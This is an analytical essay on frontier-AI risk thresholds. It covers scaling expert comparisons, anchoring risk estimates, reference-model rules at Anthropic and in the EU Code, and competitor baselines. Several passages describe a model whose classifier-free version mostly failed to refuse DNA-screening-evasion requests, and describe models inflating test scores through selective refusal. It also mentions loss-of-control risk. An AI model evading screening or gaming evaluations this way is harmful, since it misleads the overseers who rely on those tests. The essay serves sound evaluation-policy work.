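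One complete attack is therefore enough to meet the threshold, so the verdict depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of meeting it in 10 runs and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive rate, such as 2 per cent, would prevent a single lucky run from deciding the verdict, but someone would then have to defend the choice of 2 per cent. Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly to avoid that kind of argument.

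### Rewriting a threshold

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons could be rewritten, for biological weapons, with all six parts filled in. The numbers here are only illustrative:

> A model reaches this threshold unless a trial rules it out. Participants have an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and no further training in biology. Half of them, chosen at random, use the model without its safeguards. The others use the internet with all generative AI blocked. Both groups have eight weeks and the same budget to complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks. Before the trial, outside experts choose these tasks to stand in for making a known biological agent that could kill 1,000 people. The trial rules out the threshold if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates lies entirely below 10 percentage points.

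Two evaluators with the same results would now reach the same verdict. Suppose 10 per cent of participants succeed with the model and 5 per cent without it. With 60 people in each group, the interval for the difference extends to about 14 points, so the model counts as reaching the threshold. With 300 in each group, it extends to about 9 points, which rules the threshold out. A developer who wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has to produce better evidence, for example by running a larger trial.

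This precision has drawbacks. The sample threshold covers making a weapon but not obtaining or using one, and it excludes help to anyone with more training, so evaluators could agree perfectly and all miss the danger. Mowshowitz's objection to looking at a single route applies to this threshold even more strongly than to Anthropic's new wording.

The 10-point figure is also a policy choice. It does not come from a calculation of harm, which would also depend on facts such as the number of attempted attacks. The word "significantly" at least lets evaluators take such facts into account. With a fixed number, someone has to notice when those facts change and revise the threshold, and the developer can then be accused of changing it to suit itself.

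A fixed test can also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. It argued that evaluations specified in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility, which is that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment.

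A framework could keep both the precise and the general wording. If evaluators could not rule out that a model crosses the precise threshold, safeguards would apply automatically, with no argument about what "significantly" means. A trial that did rule this out would clear the model only for the route it tested, and evaluators would still have to apply the general wording to everything else.

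## Turning comparisons into a scale and tying it to known risks

Evaluators who have to apply general wording such as "significantly help" can turn their comparisons into numerical scores, which indicate how far apart the models are as well as which one is ahead. To tell whether any of the models is dangerous, they also need to know the actual risk of at least two items on the scale. Nuclear safety researchers have used this approach to estimate how often reactor operators make rare mistakes. Evaluators could do the same for AI models if they knew the risk from two of them.

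### From comparisons to scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a way of getting scores from comparisons. He assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it, and that these impressions form a bell curve around the item's score. When people compare two items, they choose the one that makes the stronger impression. They often disagree when the scores are close, because the two curves overlap, but nearly everyone gives the same answer when the scores are far apart. The share of people who choose one item therefore indicates the distance between the two scores.

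The Bradley–Terry model applies the same idea with a slightly different curve and a simpler formula. If items i and j have scores s_i and s_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Items with equal scores each win half the time. Turning the formula round gives the gap between two scores from the share of wins, P:

s_i − s_j = ln(P/(1 − P))

Suppose experts compare three AI models, A, B and C, two at a time, and choose the one whose release they think would be more likely to lead to a catastrophic attack within a year. Suppose they choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time. The gap in score between A and B is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and the gap between B and C is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If C's score is 0, B's is about 2 and A's is about 3.

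Evaluators can check these scores by testing whether experts choose A over C about 95 per cent of the time, as the scores imply. If experts chose A only 80 per cent of the time, the three models would not fit on a single scale.

However, scores of 13, 12 and 10 would fit the experts' answers equally well, because the formula uses only the gaps, which are still 1 and 2. If a developer required stronger safeguards for every model scoring above 5, none of the three would need them under the first set of scores and all three would need them under the second. The developer can't set a cut-off from comparisons alone, and more comparisons wouldn't help, because both sets of scores predict the same answers.

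The gaps also measure how reliably experts can tell two models apart, which is different from how much more dangerous one is. If A were only slightly more dangerous than B but every expert could see the difference, they would all choose A, and the formula would put the two models infinitely far apart. More careful experts would widen the gaps even though the models hadn't changed.

The spacing also depends partly on the choice of curve. Thurstone's curve and the Bradley–Terry curve give almost the same result for A, B and C. But if experts preferred one model to another 99.9 per cent of the time, the gap between those two models would be about seven times the gap between A and B on the Bradley–Terry curve, and about five times on Thurstone's.

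### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory extends this approach to tests. It treats each answer as a match between a candidate and a question, which the candidate wins by answering correctly, and estimates all the candidates' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the question's difficulty in place of the second player's score. Two candidates who took different tests can still get comparable scores if enough other candidates took both.

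Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a similar method to combine benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. Combining many of them gives a scale long enough for both. The formula is

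score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

They faced the same problem as with A, B and C. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling every α. To settle on one set of numbers, they gave WinoGrande, a fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

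The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with more convenient numbers. Epoch fixes the scale's origin and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and warns that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". Every comparison on the index would still hold if the two models were set to 30 and 50 instead. Celsius also depends on two chosen points, but those are the freezing and boiling points of water, which people care about, while Epoch's are just well-known models.

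Ho and colleagues tried to make the capability scores interpretable by linking them to time horizons. A model's time horizon, as measured by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched its index, five extra points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. An evaluator can therefore translate an index score into a rough claim about what a model can do, but the scale is still not tied to any measure of harm.

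### What the index reveals about danger

An index like this can help evaluators decide which models to examine closely. It covers models that never took the same tests, and Ho and colleagues found that it could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. If a new model scores far above the previous one, evaluators have reason to doubt that their earlier conclusions still apply.

It is much less useful for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, partly because it measures general capability. Epoch points out that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly for hacking could therefore be dangerous with an unremarkable score. Even general models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images,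 while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

Adding people to the scale makes the problem more obvious. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people do almost perfectly on some abstract reasoning tests but little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single index can't rank people above these models on one kind of test and below them on the other, so the paper uses four separate skills. Evaluators therefore can't mark one point on the general index as "human level" and treat every model above it as a capable assistant to an attacker.

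Epoch also publishes indexes for particular fields, including cybersecurity. These are more relevant to a cyber threshold, but their scores are still relative. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each field's index to the same level as the general one, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. By the same reasoning, comparing a model's cyber score with its general score would show whether hacking was one of its stronger skills, but not whether it was skilled enough to attack a hospital.

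The content of the benchmarks also matters. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software weakness. Most of the benchmarks measure that skill, but an attacker also has to find the weakness.

A small gain in the skills that benchmarks measure can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a whole attack. Evaluators tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes the attack 3 per cent of the time (0.9^32). At 98 per cent per step, it completes the attack 52 per cent of the time. Epoch similarly warns that other things people care about may not rise in a straight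 line with the index.

Cyber evaluators already have trouble interpreting high scores. *FrontierCyber*, a post by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, argues that as models solve more of the established benchmarks, it becomes harder to tell how much real-world risk their abilities imply. Irregular has responded by testing models on real systems.

A developer that used an index score as a cut-off would also have to specify a frozen version of the index. Epoch recalculates all the scores as new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly without anyone retesting it, and Epoch may revise the two fixed points. The developer couldn't simply substitute a score from another index either. Anthropic's internal version, for example, isn't directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

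### Calibrating a scale with two known probabilities

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators wanted better estimates of how often operators would make particular mistakes. They had few data, since serious mistakes are rare and experiments at working plants would have been slow and expensive. In a report for the regulator, Seaver and Stillwell (1983), in *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities*, describe several ways to get the numbers from experts. In one of them, experts say which of two errors is more likely, for many pairs of errors. Thurstone's method turns their answers into scores, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

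log₁₀(p) = a·s + b

Here p is the probability of the error, s is its score, and a and b are constants. The formula assumes that each extra point multiplies the probability by the same factor. If analysts know the probabilities of two of the errors, called anchors, they can solve for a and b. Seaver and Stillwell recommend choosing anchors near the top and bottom of the scale, and using more than two if possible.

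They favoured comparisons partly because of an experiment by Lichtenstein and colleagues. People could generally tell which of two events was more likely if one was at least twice as likely as the other, but were poor at estimating how many times more likely it was. Very small probabilities are especially hard to estimate directly. Van Dorp writes in *Paired comparison methods* that people are not born with a natural feel for probabilities of around one in a million.

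Hunns and Daniels had already used the method to estimate the probability of a train disaster. Seaver and Stillwell had used comparisons to estimate the probability of dying from various causes, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the real frequencies. Even so, they called the conversion from scores to probabilities "a particularly weak link", because there was little evidence that the logarithmic formula was right.

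Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984), in *SLIM-MAUD*, get the scores in a different way. Judges rate the conditions under which an operator works from 0 to 100 and weight them by importance. The weighted total is the task's Success Likelihood Index. In their worked example, an operator has to notice and respond to a failed pump:

| Condition | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
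| Quality of information | 0.50 | 70 | 35.0 |
| Training | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Time available | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Written procedures | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Success Likelihood Index | | | 46.5 |

The example uses two anchor tasks. Operators fail once in 100 attempts at the one with an index of 20, and once in 1,000 at the one with an index of 80. The calculation gives a failure rate of about 6 in 1,000 for the pump task.

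This answer depends on whether the formula uses the logarithm of the probability of success, as Embrey and colleagues do, or of the probability of error, as Seaver and Stillwell do. With the same index and anchors, Seaver and Stillwell's formula gives 3.6 failures in 1,000 instead of 6. The difference can be worse outside the range of the anchors. For a task with an index of 90, their formula gives about 0.7 failures in 1,000, but the formula based on success gives a probability of success slightly above 100 per cent, which is impossible. Both formulas fit the two anchors exactly, so evaluators can't use the anchors to tell which one is right.

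### How accurate the method is

Embrey and colleagues report a pilot study of six tasks, unrelated to nuclear power, in which the index had a correlation of 0.98 with the logarithm of the success rate. They then ran a larger test in which eight judges assessed 21 tasks with known failure rates. The correlation between the index and the logarithm of the failure rate was only −0.47. (The correlation should be negative because a higher index means fewer failures.) The researchers judged that a result this weak could be due to chance.

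The researchers suspected that the weights had weakened the correlation. To save time, the judges had chosen one set of weights for each of three broad types of task instead of weighting every task separately. When the researchers weighted all the conditions equally, the correlation strengthened to −0.60. It reached −0.71 after they also removed three tasks whose descriptions contained too little information. Both changes are justifiable, but the researchers made them after seeing the first result, so −0.71 probably overstates how well the method would do on new tasks. Even with a correlation of −0.71, the index accounts for only about half the variation in the logarithm of the failure rates.

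Almost all the tasks in the larger test had failure rates between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The rarest error, a missed soldered joint on an assembly line, happened about once in 20,000 attempts. The test therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the method works for one-in-a-million events.

*Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984) tested calibrated scores from comparisons against direct estimates, in which experts write down a probability. Nineteen instructors who trained reactor operators judged 35 tasks using both methods. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 for 15 broad tasks and 0.89 for 20 more specific ones. The direct estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with a standard handbook of operator error rates. The calibrated scores had a lower correlation with the handbook, given as 0.57 in the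 results table but 0.40 in the text.

Comer and colleagues concluded that direct estimates were easier to use and gave better results. In half an hour, an expert could make enough comparisons to cover about 15 tasks, or directly estimate 35 tasks with upper and lower bounds. The instructors felt that their comparisons were somewhat more accurate. Neither method was tested decisively, because nobody knew how often the errors actually occurred, and the handbook relied partly on its authors' own judgement.

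As in the jury studies, high correlations don't show that the estimates are at the right level, so they can't confirm the anchors. The correlation would still have been 0.94 if every calibrated estimate had been a hundred times too high.

The researchers tested the effect of the anchors separately by calculating the estimates with two anchors and then with four, taken from different sources. With two anchors, the choice of source made a large difference. Two anchors from the instructors' own direct estimates made the results relatively low, because one of them was extremely small, and two from the handbook made the results relatively high. With four anchors, the source mattered much less. Anchors from a third source, experiments in control-room simulators, were all close together, and so were the estimates based on them.

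Overall, these studies give evaluators little reason to expect calibrated comparisons to be more accurate than direct estimates. They do suggest that anyone who uses comparisons should have at least four anchors, spread widely across the scale.

### How an error in an anchor spreads

Suppose the experts who scored models A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0 also know that C has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of leading to a catastrophe in a year, and that B has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The formula log₁₀(p) = a·score + b relates a model's score to that chance, p. For C, −6 = a·0 + b, so b is −6. For B, −4 = a·2 − 6, so a is 1. For A, log₁₀(p) is then 3 − 6 = −3, which is a chance of one in 1,000.

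Now suppose that B's real risk is ten times lower, at 10⁻⁵. The constant a falls to 0.5, and A's risk becomes 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000. A tenfold error in B's risk has changed the estimate for A about thirtyfold, although the experts' comparisons are the same.

| Risk from C per year | Risk from B per year | Resulting risk from A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
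| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 320 |

The last two rows show a less obvious effect. Raising the risk from C lowers the estimate for A, because it makes the line between the anchors less steep. In general,

error in log p_A = t × (error in log p_B) + (1 − t) × (error in log p_C)

where t = (s_A − s_C)/(s_B − s_C). Here t is 3/2, so the formula multiplies B's error by 1.5 and C's by −0.5. If A's score were between the other two, t would be between 0 and 1, and the error in A could never be larger than the worse of the two anchor errors. If A were exactly halfway, a tenfold error in one anchor would change its estimate only about threefold. This is why it is so important to have anchors on both sides of the model in question.

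The comparisons also introduce error. If the 73 per cent figure came from 100 independent judgements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 82 per cent. Even with perfect anchors and an exact score for B, the estimate for A would then range from about one in 2,600 to one in 320.

The calculation also assumes that "more likely to lead to a catastrophe" is a single dimension. Experts might rank B above C because B is better at biology, and A above B because A is better at hacking. The scores would then mix two kinds of risk, and one pair of anchors couldn't calibrate both. Evaluators can reduce this problem by building a separate scale for each type of attack.

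Finally, it assumes a straight-line relationship between the scores and the logarithm of the risk. Two anchors can't test this assumption, because a straight line always passes through two points. The risk could stay low until a model can carry out a complete attack and then rise steeply, as in the 32-step example. A third anchor would reveal a large bend, but only within the range the anchors cover.

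### Possible anchors for AI models

No model has an observed rate of catastrophes that could serve as an anchor. A record without catastrophes sets only a loose upper limit. If n model-years of use pass without one, the highest annual rate reasonably consistent with the record is about 3/n. Fifty models in use for two years each would give 100 model-years and a limit of about 3 per cent a year. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 model-years. The risk from a model can also change after release, as attackers learn to use it or defences improve.

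Evaluators most need an estimate for the newest and most capable model, but all the earlier models are probably below it on the scale. Like A in the example, it would then lie beyond every anchor, where errors grow.

Seaver and Stillwell suggest two ways to manage without known error rates, one of which is to add events of a different type whose probabilities are known, such as deaths from various causes. Evaluators could similarly ask experts whether a model is more likely to lead to a mass-casualty attack this year than a particular dam is to fail. This could provide an anchor above the newest model, but Seaver and Stillwell warn that such comparisons may be hard for experts who don't know the other subject, and few people understand both dams and biological weapons.

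They prefer the other way, which is to have experts estimate the anchors directly. Embrey and colleagues did something similar in a field study, where judges estimated the probability of failure under the best and worst credible conditions in a real plant. *Quantification of Human Error Rates Using a SLIM-Based Approach*, a later application of the index, allows anchors with either "known" or "accepted" error rates. An accepted rate makes the calculation possible, but it may only be a number people have agreed on. If both anchors for an AI scale are guesses, the result is also a guess. The comparisons add information about spacing and let critics focus on two anchors instead of a separate estimate for every model, but they can't correct the anchors.

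Cybersecurity is the most promising area for anchors based on data, because attacks happen often enough to count. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos and describes it as a sign that AI is finding them at scale. This is evidence that one or more models have had an effect outside the laboratory. Evaluators could use it to check whether the models that score highest on cyber benchmarks also find the most real vulnerabilities.

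However, people often disclose a flaw to get it fixed, so a rise in disclosures could come before a fall in successful attacks. Counts of break-ins and financial losses would measure harm more directly, but investigators often don't know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

Even good data on cybercrime would cover mostly moderate losses. Suppose investigators found that one model contributed to 10 ransomware attacks a year and another to 100. Those figures could calibrate a scale for ransomware and give a reasonable estimate for a third model that falls between the two. Evaluators would need other data to calibrate a scale for attacks that shut down a national power grid, because those attacks may require different skills and far fewer people may attempt them.

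For catastrophic risks, evaluators can currently get at most a conditional estimate from this method, such as "if B's risk is one in 10,000 a year and C's is one in a million, A's is about one in 1,000". They should publish it alongside the results for other plausible anchors. If A is above the developer's limit with every plausible pair of anchors, the uncertainty about the anchors doesn't affect the decision. If A is above the limit with some pairs and below it with others, more comparisons between the same models won't settle the question.

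## Comparing a new model with a reference model

Developers can use comparisons to extend a decision about one model to others, although comparisons can't establish how dangerous a model is. A developer first studies one model thoroughly, with human trials and expert assessments, to settle its risk classification and decide which safeguards it needs. This becomes the reference model. Evaluators then run the same inexpensive automated tests on it and on a new model. If the new model does at least as well, the developer applies the same safeguards to it.

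The reasoning is that a more capable model can help an attacker with anything a less capable one could. If the developer can't rule out that the reference model is dangerous, it can't rule this out for a more capable one either. Evaluators therefore only need to know which model is more capable, and they can often determine that by testing.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar principle in European transport regulation, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But regulators know roughly how safe existing railways are because railways have long accident records, whereas AI developers know only how they classified the reference model.

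### Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4

By February 2026, Anthropic was using this procedure for known types of chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), every model with "similar or greater general capabilities" relative to Claude Opus 4 needed the company's stronger safeguards. Opus 4 had received them as a precaution. Anthropic had ruled out the need for them in a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.

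The rule depends on capability rather than release date. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the stronger safeguards in February. Haiku 4.5 was newer than Opus 4 but less capable, and it had the lighter safeguards.

Anthropic reserved its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it was less clear which safeguards should apply. It didn't run one on Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reported the result for Opus 4 instead. This is reasonable if the only decision is which of two sets of safeguards to apply, since Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be less helpful than Opus 4. But the most direct evidence of how much Anthropic's best model helped people therefore came from an older, weaker model.

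The rule determined which safeguards applied, but not how much risk the models posed. Anthropic acknowledged "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed" by Opus 4 and its successors. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on laboratory skill, and the tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Showing that a new model outscores Opus 4 does not resolve these uncertainties.

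The rule also has no upper limit. A model slightly better than Opus 4 and one far more useful to an attacker would get the same safeguards, even if those safeguards were adequate only for the first. The developer has to study a more capable model directly to find out when the safeguards stop being adequate.

A mistake about either reference model carries over to every model classified by comparison with it. If Anthropic was too cautious about Opus 4, later models have safeguards they don't need, which costs money and may block some legitimate biology work. If Anthropic was wrong to clear Sonnet 4, other models cleared by comparison with it may be dangerous and lack the safeguards. A developer with a limited budget should therefore study the lower reference model more carefully.

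### Choosing the reference models and tests

Reference models are most useful when they are close to the boundary. A model that falls between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 may need a trial, because neither comparison is enough to classify it. If Anthropic had used a much weaker model than Sonnet 4 as its lower reference, more models would have fallen between the two references.

Evaluators should also retest the reference model whenever they improve their methods. If they give a new model better tools than the reference model had, they will overestimate its relative strength, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards. Testing the new model less thoroughly than the reference model is more dangerous, because the new model could then seem weaker than a reference model it actually matches.

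Evaluators also have to choose how many tests must agree on which model is more capable. Anthropic's models did not rank in the same order on every test. On one long virology task, Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4, although Haiku 4.5 still scored below the cut-off for stronger safeguards. Anthropic based its rule on general capability and did not specify how many tests a model had to lead on.

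The number of tests a new model must win before it requires stronger safeguards matters a great deal. Suppose the new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, so chance decides which does better on each of five independent tests. The new model then has a 3 per cent chance of winning all five and a 97 per cent chance of winning at least one. A developer that required stronger safeguards only for models that won every test would almost always miss this one, although it is just as dangerous as the reference model.

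A safer rule is to require stronger safeguards, or at least a trial, if the new model wins any test, but weaker models will often win one too. A model with a 20 per cent chance of winning each of the five tests would win at least one 67 per cent of the time. In practice the chance would be lower, because a model that does well on one biology test tends to do well on others.

A recent assessment shows how much the rule can matter. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". The results compare with those of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, or of earlier models generally, as follows:

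| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 3 points higher |
| Updated version of the same test | About 3 points higher |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower |
| World-Class Biology | Lower |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 3 points lower (69.8 against 72.8 per cent) |

GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor on three tests and worse on three. It would count as exceeding its predecessor if the rule required only one win, but not if the rule required a majority. Developers who chose the rule after seeing these results could get either answer, so they have to choose it beforehand.

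Evaluators also have to decide how large a difference to ignore. If two equally capable models each answered 300 questions once, scored around 60 per cent and made unrelated mistakes, their scores would differ by 3 points or more nearly half the time. Running the questions many times, as SecureBio does, removes some of this noise, but the difference still depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test.

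The allowance for noise should make it harder to clear a model. If chance could plausibly account for a difference of 4 points, a model that scores 2 points below the lower reference model may have a true score above it. Evaluators could require a new model to score at least 4 points below that reference model before they clear it without a trial.

### Comparing models without their safeguards

A framework uses capability to decide which safeguards a model needs, so evaluators should compare models with their safeguards removed. Otherwise, a very capable model that refuses most dangerous questions could look weaker than a less capable one that answers them, and the developer might conclude that the more capable model didn't need the safeguards that caused its low score.

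SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that differed only in their safeguards. One had no biological safeguards. Another lacked the separate classifiers that block dangerous biological requests, but the model itself could still refuse them. Others had the full safeguards that OpenAI planned to release.

The table's comparisons of biological knowledge use the version without classifiers, and SecureBio left out questions that the model refused. This is a reasonable correction, but if two models refuse different questions, their scores are based on different sets of questions. A model could also score higher by refusing questions it would have got wrong. Testing both models with all their safeguards removed avoids this problem.

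Evaluators still need to test the safeguarded versions, because those are what most people will use. SecureBio's most important finding came from such a comparison. With their classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models refused every request in the DNA-screening test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The full production safeguards blocked every request throughout, but classifiers can fail, and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

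SecureBio discovered this because it had earlier models to compare with. It reported preliminary findings four days after getting access, sooner than an uplift trial lasting several weeks could have produced a result. Comparing a new model with earlier ones is a quick way to detect a change, even when nobody knows how dangerous the earlier models were.

The finding of no step change in capability is reassuring only if GPT-6 Astra's risk was acceptable and its safeguards were adequate. Going back another step to GPT-5.5 would not help much, because SecureBio also described that model relative to others when it tested it in April, as one of the best performers on its knowledge tests. Someone has to study one of these models directly before the comparisons can support a conclusion about the level of risk.

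### Drift

Even when every comparison is accurate, a series of small improvements can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer thoroughly studies a model that scores 40 on some test, then gives each new release the same risk classification as the previous one if its score is no more than 5 points higher. The tenth new release could score 90 and still have the classification of the model that scored 40, the only one anyone has thoroughly studied.

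The developer can prevent this by comparing every release with the original model. If it kept the 5-point limit, the second release, with a score of 50, would already require a new study. GPT-6.2 Astra's 3-point gain in virology would be within the limit if GPT-6 Astra were the fixed reference. If each release were compared only with the one before it, the same gain would also be acceptable after ten previous gains of 3 points.

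A fixed reference gets out of date, however. The developer may have classified the reference model when attackers had worse tools or when defences were weaker. New models may also score so close to 100 per cent that evaluators can tell they are better than it but not by how much.

Some thresholds compare a model with the resources available in a fixed year, as OpenAI's does with 2021. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* says such thresholds may also be too inflexible in the long term, because risk from the wider environment changes.

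Developers can replace an old reference model without causing drift if they study its replacement as thoroughly as they studied the original. A model that was classified only by comparison with a reference model should not become a reference model itself. The developer could commit in advance to a new study every year, or sooner if a model scores 15 points above the current reference. This would cost much less than a full trial for every release.

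### The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show they comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under this chapter, a company can skip some requirements, including independent external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

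To qualify as a safe reference model, a model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment process. In the second case, the company must have found the model's risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. In either case, the company must know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes it does if it developed the model. There must also be no other good reason to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

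The new model then has to meet three conditions for the type of risk in question:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on any relevant test of general capability or of capabilities specific to that risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially increase the risk.
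- The company knows of no other difference, including in the model's behaviour or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

Companies must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model.

Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 imposed safeguards on models that matched or exceeded its reference model, whereas the European rule relaxes requirements for models that don't exceed theirs. The EU is therefore right to require every relevant test to show that a model doesn't exceed its reference, since a mistake would mean less scrutiny of a dangerous model. It is also right to require tests specific to each risk, because a model trained mainly on biology could have modest general capability and still be dangerous.

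Suppose GPT-6 Astra were a safe reference model for biological risk. GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify as similarly safe only if OpenAI could show that its gains on three tests were negligible or did not materially increase the risk. The early version's failure to refuse requests might also have disqualified the new model, although OpenAI could have argued that its production safeguards still blocked all those requests.

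Deciding whether an increase in risk is "material" poses the same difficulty as deciding whether help is "significant". Evaluators using the rule can avoid that judgement only when the new model does no better than the reference model on any test.

The Code does not completely prevent drift either. A similarly safe model could become a reference model once the company had completed the full risk assessment, even if no outside evaluator had tested it. Small increases in risk that the company disregarded at each step could then accumulate. The Code could fix this by requiring independent evaluation of every new reference model.

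If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the Code gives the company six months to find another suitable reference model or meet the requirements it skipped for the models that relied on the first one. Six months is a long time when OpenAI and Anthropic release several models a year, but without this rule the original mistake could persist indefinitely.

### Using competitors' models as the baseline

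A developer can also compare its model with the most dangerous one already released. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call this a "post-AI" baseline, as opposed to a "pre-AI" one such as the technology of 2023. They find that developers do not consistently specify which kind they use.

Alaga and Chen worry about a baseline that rises with every release. Suppose, with invented figures, that six developers each release four models a year, and that each release adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual probability of a catastrophe. Each of the 24 releases might look harmless compared with what is already available, but together they add 1.2 percentage points in a year. No developer can prevent this industry-wide drift by fixing its own reference model if the others keep moving theirs.

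Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company weakens its safeguards and others do the same to stay competitive.

Developers reply that the harm they cause depends on what is already available. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but two companies could still take turns lowering their standards as long as each kept them slightly above a third company's.

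OpenAI used both types of comparison when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. To estimate what attackers could do with the model, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. That version was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. OpenAI also compared the version with other companies' open-weight models and found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public.

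The comparison with o3 is the better evidence that gpt-oss was below the threshold, because OpenAI had already classified o3 against a fixed standard. The comparison with other open-weight models shows only that the release changed little, which could have been true even if all the models were dangerous. An open-weight release also raises the baseline permanently, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

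The argument from availability is strongest for theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model less capable than one that anybody can download. The EU's Code exempts such models from its security requirements.

It is less convincing for other kinds of misuse. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know that a more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to switch to that model. Attackers may also use two models with different strengths to do something that neither could help with alone. If a well-known company removes its safeguards because an obscure model has none, it could help attackers who would never have found the obscure model.

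The argument also does not work well for accidents, which become more likely as more people use unsafe models. Each additional model may add a separate risk of losing control over an AI system. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent.

A company that wants to weaken its safeguards also has to assess a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, which is hard because it often has only published information. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Companies also have a financial reason to conclude that a competitor's safeguards are worse than their own.

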